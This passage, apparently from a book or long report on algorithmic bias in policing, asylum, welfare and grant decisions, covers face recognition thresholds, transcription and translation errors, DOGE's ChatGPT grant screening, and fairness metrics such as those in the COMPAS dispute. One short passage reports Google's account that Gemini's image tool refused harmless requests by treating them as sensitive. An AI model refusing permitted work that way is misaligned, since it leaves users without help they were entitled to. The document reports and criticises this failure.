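The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, and ministers first learned of the bias that October, according to *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). Police chiefs learned of it in September. Their national council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased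 facial recognition technology*, cite council documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

The forces' concern was reasonable, because a search that returns nobody may leave a rapist unidentified, whereas a wrong face on a list does no harm if the officers who check it reject it. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator examine every potential match and must find other evidence before acting. Critics reply that these checks can fail and that convenience cannot justify racial bias. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias.

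The dispute depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which neither side has published. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false results for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000, while the share of people correctly found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, most of the lost leads would have been false. But blur and bad lighting lower the scores of true matches too, so a higher threshold may have removed many culprits from the lists. Forces could find out by taking old cases in which other evidence had identified the culprit and running the pictures at both thresholds.

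A higher threshold would not have removed every difference. At 0.9, the software made no false matches, but among volunteers who were in the database, it found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people, 87% of Black people and 83% of Black men. The remaining bias is in missed matches. The higher threshold puts fewer innocent people under suspicion, but victims are less likely to see an offender caught if the offender is Black.

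The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office has stated that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's table, the rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and exceeds that only at lower thresholds. The police setting at the time of that statement was therefore probably around 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

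Outside bodies could not take part in the debate because they did not know about the bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data protection regulator learned of it only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the association of elected police commissioners said the absence of known harm up to then was "more by luck than design". Known harm followed within months, when police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Police held his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

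### The replacement, and how widely algorithms differ

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and reference photographs. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found the right person in every search and returned nobody when the person was absent. Since it made no errors in that range, no group did worse than another.

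Results differed between groups outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, false results were more common for people aged 21 to 29 (8.2%) than for those over 41 (2.8%), though the laboratory reported no significant difference by ethnicity. At 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The new software is far better, but whether it is biased in use will still depend on the threshold.

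A perfect score on 401 people also doesn't rule out rare problems. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If the algorithm failed badly on one Black woman in 100, there would be a 55% chance that it failed badly on none of these 60.

In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to use only the settings without significant bias. Six days later, answering another member, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. Police had not yet tried the new system in operations, and a decision on rolling it out would follow the trial. In November, the inspectors still found that the algorithm wrongly flagged ethnic minorities more often. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised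 a law with an independent body to enforce standards, but Parliament has not passed one yet.

Police could have had better software sooner. The Cognitec version they use dates from about 2020, and the company has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec's *Independent Vendor Tests* says that its newer software showed very little variation in false matches between groups in NIST's tests. This is the company's own account, but buyers can check it because NIST ran the tests. Police in London and South Wales use an algorithm from a third company, NEC. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the laboratory found no variation between groups when it tested that algorithm on searches of still pictures.

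Test results for one face recognition algorithm are weak evidence about another, and a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. Some algorithms score matches from 0 to 1 and others into the thousands, and even on two scales from 0 to 1, the same score can represent different degrees of similarity. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that Essex Police wrongly applied one algorithm's threshold to another in its street cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force chose a threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives, but that figure came from tests of NEC's algorithm and Essex used Corsight's. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force suspended the cameras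 after a study found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than others.

### Speech: who gets an accurate transcript

Police interviews, court hearings and emergency calls all produce recordings that someone has to turn into text. Researchers usually score speech recognition software by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

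In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The systems were worse at recognising the sounds of Black speakers' speech, most likely because their training recordings contained too few Black speakers.

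Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so those percentages no longer describe the systems an agency would buy. But a transcript with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake. If a witness says "I didn't see him with the gun" and the transcript reads "I did see him with the gun", one word in seven is wrong, an error rate of 14%. Dropping "the" would give the same error rate without changing the meaning.

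Newer transcription systems can also invent speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that in about 1% of recordings, OpenAI's Whisper transcribed whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a false claim about a person. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as do many people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In a police interview, people who have trouble speaking would therefore be most at risk of having a confession invented for them. The invented sentence would read as fluently as the rest of the transcript, so only someone who listened to the recording would discover it.

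### Translation: a pronoun can decide a case

Translation errors fall mainly on people who speak languages with little translated text for a system to learn from. In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, Deck (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose claim a US court rejected because her written statement did not match her interviews. She said in the interviews that she had gone through an event alone, but the statement seemed to place other people with her. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

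The error was small, but asylum officials often treat an inconsistency as a sign of lying. An applicant who speaks French or Spanish is less likely to face such an error and more likely to find someone in the office who can spot it.

Social media posts carry a similar risk because police may read them without context. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted "good morning" in Arabic beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer. Facebook had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Police released him a few hours later after realising the mistake.

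Language models now translate far better than the tools in these two cases, but some sentences lack the information a translation needs. Persian has one word, *u*, for both "he" and "she". Suppose a man seeks asylum because he had a relationship with another man, and tells an official in Persian that he lived with his partner and that *u* was arrested. A system that writes "she was arrested" undermines his claim. A good interpreter would ask which he meant, but software that always produces a fluent sentence gives the official no reason to ask.

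### Summaries of asylum and care cases

A reader can compare an inaccurate sentence in a summary with the original, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing in the summary would prompt the reader to check.

The Home Office tried a tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. In ordinary use, someone would have to read the transcripts to find the faulty summaries, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. If an applicant mentions being tortured once in a long interview and the summary leaves it out, a caseworker in a hurry may never learn of it.

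The 9% figure also doesn't show whose interviews the tool summarises badly. People who have suffered trauma may tell their story out of order, and an interpreter's phrasing may be awkward, either of which could make a transcript harder to summarise. To find out, the Home Office would need to break down the errors by language, nationality and type of claim.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman took the case notes of 617 older people from a London council, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Those written by Google's Gemma described men's physical and mental health problems more often and more directly. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a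 complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman's, based on otherwise identical notes, described her as independent. Councils base the amount of care they provide on need, so a woman could receive less help because of such a summary.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, which suggests that the bias depends on the model and that a council could avoid it by testing models before choosing one. Both models are now several generations old, so a council would have to test current ones.

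Gemma misread the notes, since a perfect summary would mention poor mobility whether the notes used "Mr" or "Mrs". But the cause may be an association the model learned from human writing.

### A bag of crisps

Object detection software draws a box around each thing it finds in a camera image and scores how closely the contents resemble a category such as "gun". In October 2025, such a system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an empty Doritos bag held by a student, Taki Allen, as a possible gun. Armed police arrived, ordered Allen to the ground and handcuffed him. *The Guardian* reported that school security staff had already cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer.

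Such mistakes are hard to avoid because guns in schools are rare. Suppose a district's camera system examines two million objects a day and mistakes one harmless object in a million for a gun. Even this very low error rate would produce two false alerts a day, or about 360 in a 180-day school year. If students bring in two guns that year and the system detects both, more than 99% of its alerts will be false.

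Allen is Black, but his case alone cannot show whether the software is biased, because nobody knows if it would have flagged a white student holding the same bag in the same way. A district could test this by filming students of different skin colours carrying the same phones, umbrellas and snack bags in the corridors and lighting where it uses the cameras. Even if the software treated them all alike, only students at schools with such cameras could face armed police because of a false alert.

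## Errors from misreading instructions

A system can read a file correctly and still harm someone because of an official's instructions about what to do with it. Language models take instructions in ordinary sentences, which can be unjust, clear but misapplied, or too vague to apply.

Suppose the benefits office now uses a language model to sort applications. One manager types, "List every applicant who mentions a mosque, so that we can refuse them," and the model carries out this biased order accurately. Another manager asks for every applicant with a monthly income above $1,500. That instruction is clear, but the model misapplies it and lists someone who earns $9,000 a year, because it took the yearly figure for a monthly one. A third manager asks for every applicant who "seems suspicious" without explaining what counts as suspicious, so the model relies on whatever it has learned to associate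 with the word, perhaps clumsy English or a foreign address.

Each failure needs a different remedy:

| Failure | Effect of a better model | Effect of clearer wording | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased order | Finds more of the people it targets | Makes the order more exact | Withdraw the order |
| Clear instruction misapplied | Fewer errors | Little | Repair or replace the system, or do that step another way |
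| Vague instruction | Fills the gap more consistently | Closes the gap | Have someone with authority decide what the words mean |

If an instruction leaves a term undefined, nobody can say what a perfect system would do with it, so asking whether a perfect system would still be biased does not help.

An office can tell these failures apart by giving several competent people the same instruction and files as the model. If the people agree with each other but not with the model, the model is misapplying a clear instruction. If they disagree, the instruction is vague. If they all reach the model's answers and the result is still unjust, the fault is in the instruction itself. This method can fail when the people share a prejudice, because they may agree about who seems suspicious.

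### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

The cancelled humanities grants involved all three failures. According to McMahon, Justin Fox of DOGE began by searching the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the legal advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, notes that there were no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

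Fox then turned to ChatGPT and asked whether each description related "at all to DEI". He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not open the grant applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | It explores an event that affected Black civil rights |
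| Anthology of fiction by Soviet Jewish writers | It explores their engagement with the Holocaust |
| Whaling museum's new pavilion | It aims to create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concerts | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of students |

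DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. According to McMahon's judgment, DOGE ended 1,057 grants solely because it had identified them as related to DEI. It ended more than 1,400 in all, so over 340 lost their funding without that label.

### What the court decided

The government argued, correctly, that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech. It may also choose what to say when it pays people to deliver its own message. But McMahon held that these grants paid for the scholars' own speech. Grantees can hold the copyright, and the grant terms require a notice that a work's views are not necessarily the agency's. Congress had not barred the agency from funding work on diversity, and the statute specifically lets it support work on the culture of minority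 and tribal communities. McMahon therefore held that DOGE had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint, and had violated it a second time by cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration.

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give people equal protection. If the government classifies people by race or religion, it must usually show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. McMahon found that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants, and that its reasons failed even the most lenient legal test.

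Two grants about veterans illustrate the finding. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a program in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss books about war. The projects also differed in other ways, so this is not a clean paired test. Fox's testimony is stronger evidence. When a lawyer asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

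The equal protection finding may be easier to challenge than the free speech finding. DOGE sorted projects by subject, so a white historian could have lost a grant for studying Black history. The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits. McMahon rejected that as contrary to the evidence, but an appeals court could distinguish between a project's subject and the grant recipient's identity.

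The court also found that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, which would have made the cancellations unlawful even if Fox had never used ChatGPT.

### The "intermediary step" argument

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox had testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step" used to bring out the relevant context from each description.

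This argument could hold in principle. An official might use a language model to find relevant passages, then read them and apply a lawful standard. The model's opinion would then matter much less, because the official would have decided independently.

McMahon found that nothing like this had happened. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and set the criterion. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets used to select grants. Neither he nor the government could identify one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox also defended several of the classifications under oath. McMahon compared the argument to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it," and held that AI classifications the government adopts in its official actions are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

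Better checking might have spared the whaling museum, but it would not have made the criterion lawful. The court held that the government's use of the classifications caused the constitutional injury, so an official who confirmed that each project expressed a disfavored viewpoint would still have been penalising that viewpoint.

### The appeal

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which listed the case as ongoing in August. The ACLS (2026), one of the scholarly groups that sued, told grantees that the government had to comply with the ruling during the appeal and urged them to file for reinstatement by July 13. McMahon's order cancels the termination letters and bars the agency from giving the money to others on the basis of those letters, but it does not require immediate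 payment.

The appeals court could reverse the ruling without addressing AI. The government argues that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon disagreed because the scholars relied on the Constitution rather than their grant agreements. But in 2025 the Supreme Court gave the government at least partial emergency relief in two other grant cases on similar grounds. If the scholars lost on this point, the decision would not show that Fox's use of ChatGPT was constitutional.

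### Which failure was it?

The main problem in this case was a biased order, but vague wording extended it to projects that even a hostile official might have left alone. Fox wanted to find projects about particular groups, and ChatGPT found them, including the Colfax documentary and the Soviet Jewish anthology. When lawyers later asked Fox about the documentary, he agreed with the reasoning.

The instruction was also vague. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not think the Colfax documentary was DEI. If two officials who handled the same list could not agree on what DEI meant, ChatGPT had no settled meaning to apply, and it seems to have relied on loose associations. The whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", and the concert recordings were "cultural heritage".

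The words "at all" made this worse. Suppose that of 1,000 descriptions, 100 are clearly about DEI, 600 are clearly not, and 300 have some arguable connection. A model that takes "at all" literally will answer "Yes" 400 times, and 300 of those answers will be for arguable cases. Fox's prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so a reader could not tell from the output which cases were clear and which were arguable.

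The required format may have caused further errors. Fox told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. A language model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on the words before it. Unless the model works through the question before it starts to write, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict and may only justify it. McMahon suggests another possibility, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is plausible but unproven, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No".

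Some answers seem to misapply the term DEI. No ordinary definition of it covers a history of plastics lobbying or the well-being of students in a medical humanities course.

Correcting such mistakes might not have saved many grants, because DOGE also ended hundreds that had no DEI label. The government argued that the court should check whether each grant was labeled correctly. McMahon replied that the legal wrong did not depend on the label's accuracy, because DOGE had acted on the label.

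### The veterans' contracts tool

DOGE used a more elaborate prompt at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans and pays them benefits. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, built a tool that used a language model to decide which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and published its findings that June. The tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

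A company that loses a contract has not lost a civil liberty, but the same faults could occur in a tool that reads asylum claims or welfare files. In the contract case, outsiders were able to inspect the code.

The tool's first fault was giving the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 1,600 words. With a 60,000-character contract, the model received one-sixth of the text. Government contracts often open with standard forms and clauses, so the model might never have received a description of the actual work. The program could have sent long contracts in several parts, or at least marked them as incomplete. Neither better wording nor a more intelligent model could have solved the problem with the same extract.

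The prompt also left its main terms undefined. Its instructions were to protect direct patient care and to mark contracts as "munchable" if they were several layers removed from the care of veterans, but it did not explain how to count layers. A contract to maintain a scanner might be one layer from a patient, because doctors need the scanner, or two, because the contractor never treats anyone.

Another test was whether VA employees could easily do the work themselves. The answer depended on the department's staff and their skills, which the contract did not describe, so the model would have had to guess even with a perfect definition of "easily." An office should remove such a question from the prompt or supply the missing facts.

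The errors in contract values were a different kind of failure, because the instruction to extract a contract's total value was reasonably clear and the model misapplied it. The model's output listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The best remedy was to take the figures from existing government spending records instead of from a language model.

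Lavingia acknowledged the errors but told ProPublica that VA staff checked the results, and that nobody should simply do what the code said. Staff with the full contract in front of them could correct a wrong value or keep a necessary service. But how well they could do this depended on how much time they had and whether they felt free to disagree, since people tend to accept a machine's answer (automation bias). ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Staff may have had their own reasons for those cancellations, so this does not prove that the tool caused them.

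### A missing exception and a misleading word

An instruction can also fail because its author did not think of the exceptions. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of historical figures and received some with the wrong race or sex, including Black and Asian people in the uniforms of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped the system from generating images of people. Its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a post called *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

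According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

This is Google's own account, and it omits the exact instructions and training examples. If it is right, the main fault was a general rule without limits. A user could make a clear request and still get a false picture because the developer had made an adjustment the user could not see. An office faces the same risk even if it writes its prompts carefully. Google has long since replaced the system, and inaccurate pictures from a private company do not by themselves violate anyone's civil liberties.

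NBC News reported in January 2026 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had used an AI tool to find recruits with law enforcement experience. These recruits could take a four-week online course, while others needed eight weeks of in-person training at a federal academy, including training in immigration law and firearms. Unnamed officials said the tool had mistakenly sent people to the shorter course because their résumés contained the word "officer". Some had been compliance officers, and others had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

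The officials said that ICE discovered the mistake in the fall of 2025, began checking résumés by hand and took steps to give the recruits the missing training. They also said new officers receive further training at field offices before they go out on the street. The report therefore does not show that the error led to an unlawful arrest. But the people most at risk from such an error are those whom a poorly trained officer might stop, search or detain, rather than the job applicants.

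The cause depends on what someone told the tool to do. If the instruction was to find people who had worked in law enforcement, the tool misapplied it, because "compliance officer" is not a law enforcement job. If the instruction was to search for the word "officer", the tool followed it correctly, and the mistake was using a job title as a proxy for experience. A reviewer would need to see both the instruction and the results to tell which happened.

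### Rewriting a vague prompt

Rewriting Fox's question about DEI would have made an unlawful purpose more precise. The recruit case is a better one to practice on, because an agency has a legitimate reason to ask about experience. Suppose that an office begins with this prompt:

> Does this résumé show law enforcement experience?

A version that someone could review might read:

> Decide whether the applicant has spent at least 12 months in law enforcement jobs with the power to make arrests. Count a job only if the employer was a government agency and the job carried arrest powers, as with a police officer or deputy sheriff. Do not count private security work, internships, jobs the applicant only hopes to get, or a job just because its title includes "officer", "agent" or "enforcement". Before answering, copy the exact words from the résumé that show the employer, the job and the dates.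 Answer "Yes" if the résumé shows that the applicant meets all of these requirements, "No" if it shows that the applicant does not, and "Unclear" if information is missing, the text is incomplete, or the job might or might not carry arrest powers.

Under this version, someone who has worked only as a bank compliance officer gets "No", and so does someone who only hopes to join ICE. A person who spent four years as a police officer in Tampa gets "Yes". A former prison officer gets "Unclear", because only some prison officers have arrest powers. Anyone who gets "Unclear" goes to a human reviewer, and the office assigns them to the full course unless the reviewer confirms their experience.

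The definition contains policy choices that a language model should not make. Twelve months is an invented figure, and an agency might have good reasons to require three years. Once the number is in the prompt, a supervisor can object to it, and a recruit can argue that the office applied it wrongly. When the prompt contained only the original question, neither could know what standard the model used.

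Putting the evidence before the answer gives the model relevant material to work from and lets a reviewer check the result quickly. A simple program can also catch invented quotations by checking whether the copied words appear in the résumé, though not real quotations that the model has misunderstood.

Staff have to check each résumé marked "Unclear". If 300 of 1,000 résumés are marked this way and each takes five minutes, the checks take 25 hours. An impatient manager may be tempted to treat "Unclear" as "Yes". But a large number of unclear cases is useful. If most come from former prison officers, the agency can decide how to treat that job and add the decision to the definition.

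The model may not follow the instructions even when they are worded more clearly, so the office still has to test the prompt on résumés that experts have already marked. It should also remove names and other personal details that the decision does not require, because telling a model to ignore them may not be enough.

A written definition can also expose a biased order before anyone acts on it. Fox testified that he identified minority subjects by whether a project was "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". If the prompt had required him to write down that definition, an agency lawyer could have challenged it before DOGE sent any termination letters.

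## Measures of unequal error and why they conflict

A reviewer can compare several measures to check whether a system treats two groups differently, and these often lead to different conclusions. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no useful system can make every measure equal between the groups, so someone has to decide which inequalities to accept.

### What a reviewer can measure

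Suppose a court uses a risk model to decide which defendants to jail until trial, and the model flags the people it expects to reoffend. Suppose also that we somehow know what each of 2,000 defendants would do if released:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Would reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Would not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 675 |
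| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who would not reoffend | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | Missed ÷ all who would reoffend | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | Correctly flagged ÷ all flagged | 70% | 70% |

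Each measure matters for a different liberty. The selection rate measures how often the state interferes with members of a group. It matters most for privacy, because a search or a home visit is an intrusion even when the suspicion is correct. The false positive rate measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong lose their freedom. Precision matters for due process because it measures how strongly a flag justifies acting against someone. If flags were right 70% of the time for one group and 40% for another, a court that treated all flags alike would jail people in the second group on weaker grounds.

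The false negative rate mainly concerns victims, who have a claim to equal protection from the state. It can also matter to the people a system scores if a flag brings them help, because anyone the system misses loses that benefit. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the example of a federal probation tool meant to direct people to services.

A fifth measure, calibration, applies to scores instead of flags. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whichever group they belong to. A judge can then give a score the same weight for everyone, which supports a fair hearing. COMPAS, a commercial model that rates defendants from 1 to 10, was not calibrated for gender in Broward County, Florida. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often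 as men with a score of five. A judge who jailed everyone with a seven and released everyone with a six would therefore have jailed some women who were less likely to reoffend than the men released.

### Why the measures conflict

Groups A and B have equal precision and equal false negative rates, but an innocent person in group A is three times as likely to go to jail. This follows from the base rates, which are 50% and 25%. Call the base rate *p*, the precision PPV (for "positive predictive value"), and the two error rates FPR and FNR. In a group of N people:

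1. N × p people would reoffend, and the model flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. At 70% precision, that is 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged.
4. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who would not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The N cancels out, which leaves the formula Chouldechova published:

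FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

For group A, this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 30%. For group B, it is 1/3 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 10%. Group A has more people who would reoffend, so it gets more correct flags. At the same precision, it must also get more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer people who would not reoffend.

The court can make the false positive rates equal, but doing so makes another measure unequal. If it cut group A's rate to 10% and kept precision at 70%, the model would have to miss 77% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 30% of group B's. If it raised group B's rate to 30% instead, the model would wrongly flag 225 people in that group rather than 75, precision there would fall to 44%, and no one in group A would benefit. A better model might wrongly flag only 50 people in group A, which would make both error rates equal, but then a flag would be right 87.5% of the time for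 group A and 70% for group B.

That better model would still have unequal selection rates, flagging 40% of group A and 25% of group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal frameworks rely on selection rates, which a reviewer can calculate without knowing anyone's true outcome. It recommends checking whether base rates differ before requiring equal selection rates. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work has shown that when base rates differ, a model cannot satisfy any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration at once.

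### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out most of this theory because of an argument about COMPAS. In 2016 journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and checked whom police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures, which treat any score of five or more as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
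|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that precision was the right test, and that a higher-risk score was about as likely to be correct for either race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who used COMPAS, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

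Both sides had their numbers right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. Because the base rates differed, COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates for Black and white defendants. But the difference in base rates does not explain the whole gap in false positive rates. If precision and false negative rates had both been equal, it would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and its slightly higher precision for Black defendants offset only part of that effect.

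The data also contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had correctly dropped non-reoffenders it could not follow for two years, but had kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped for the same reason. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and precision to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defense looks weaker, since about half of all the flags were wrong.

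Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives one sentence to everyone who is flagged and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant release, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white ones. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false flag were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

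Base rates also affect whether a court can rely on a model that did well somewhere else. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that its precision was 47% in Broward County, where 17.3% of defendants met a broad definition of violent reoffending. If only 5% did, which is closer to the usual figure for defendants awaiting trial, the same error rates would give a precision of 18%. At that precision, a court that jailed everyone the model flagged would jail between five and six people for each violent offense it prevented.

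### The impossibility proofs and their exceptions

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that must meet three conditions at once. The scores must be calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the people in each group who score 20% reoffend. The average score must also be the same in both groups for people who would reoffend, and the same in both groups for people who would not.

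A few lines of algebra show the problem. Let *y* be the average score of people who would reoffend and *x* the average score of everyone else. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

(1−p)x + py = p, so x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y)

If *p* differs between the groups, *x* and *y can* both be the same across groups only when the model predicts perfectly, with *y* at 100% and *x* at zero. For example, if people who would reoffend score 60% on average in both groups, those who would not will average 40% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 13% in a group with a base rate of 25%.

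The other exception is equal base rates, which make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Even if fraud were equally common among immigrants and everyone else in the invented benefits office, its screen would still wrongly flag immigrants six times as often. That disparity would not be mathematically unavoidable. Perfect prediction is out of reach for human behavior, but matching systems can come close, like the face recognition algorithm that made no errors over a wide range of thresholds. For simple flags, the formula allows a looser exception. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses some of the people it should catch.

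Aiming for rough equality does not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software, so replacing the model with a person would not remove the trade-off. It assumes that the system's use does not change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes that assumption. For example, if a court used its scores to offer people treatment or housing, and fewer of them reoffended as a result, the base rates could move closer together.

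### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination, because it can appear even when a court treats everyone by the same rule. Imagine that every defendant has either a 40% or a 10% risk of reoffending, that the model estimates these risks correctly, and that the court jails anyone whose risk is at least 25%:

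| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 40% (jailed) | 500 | 200 |
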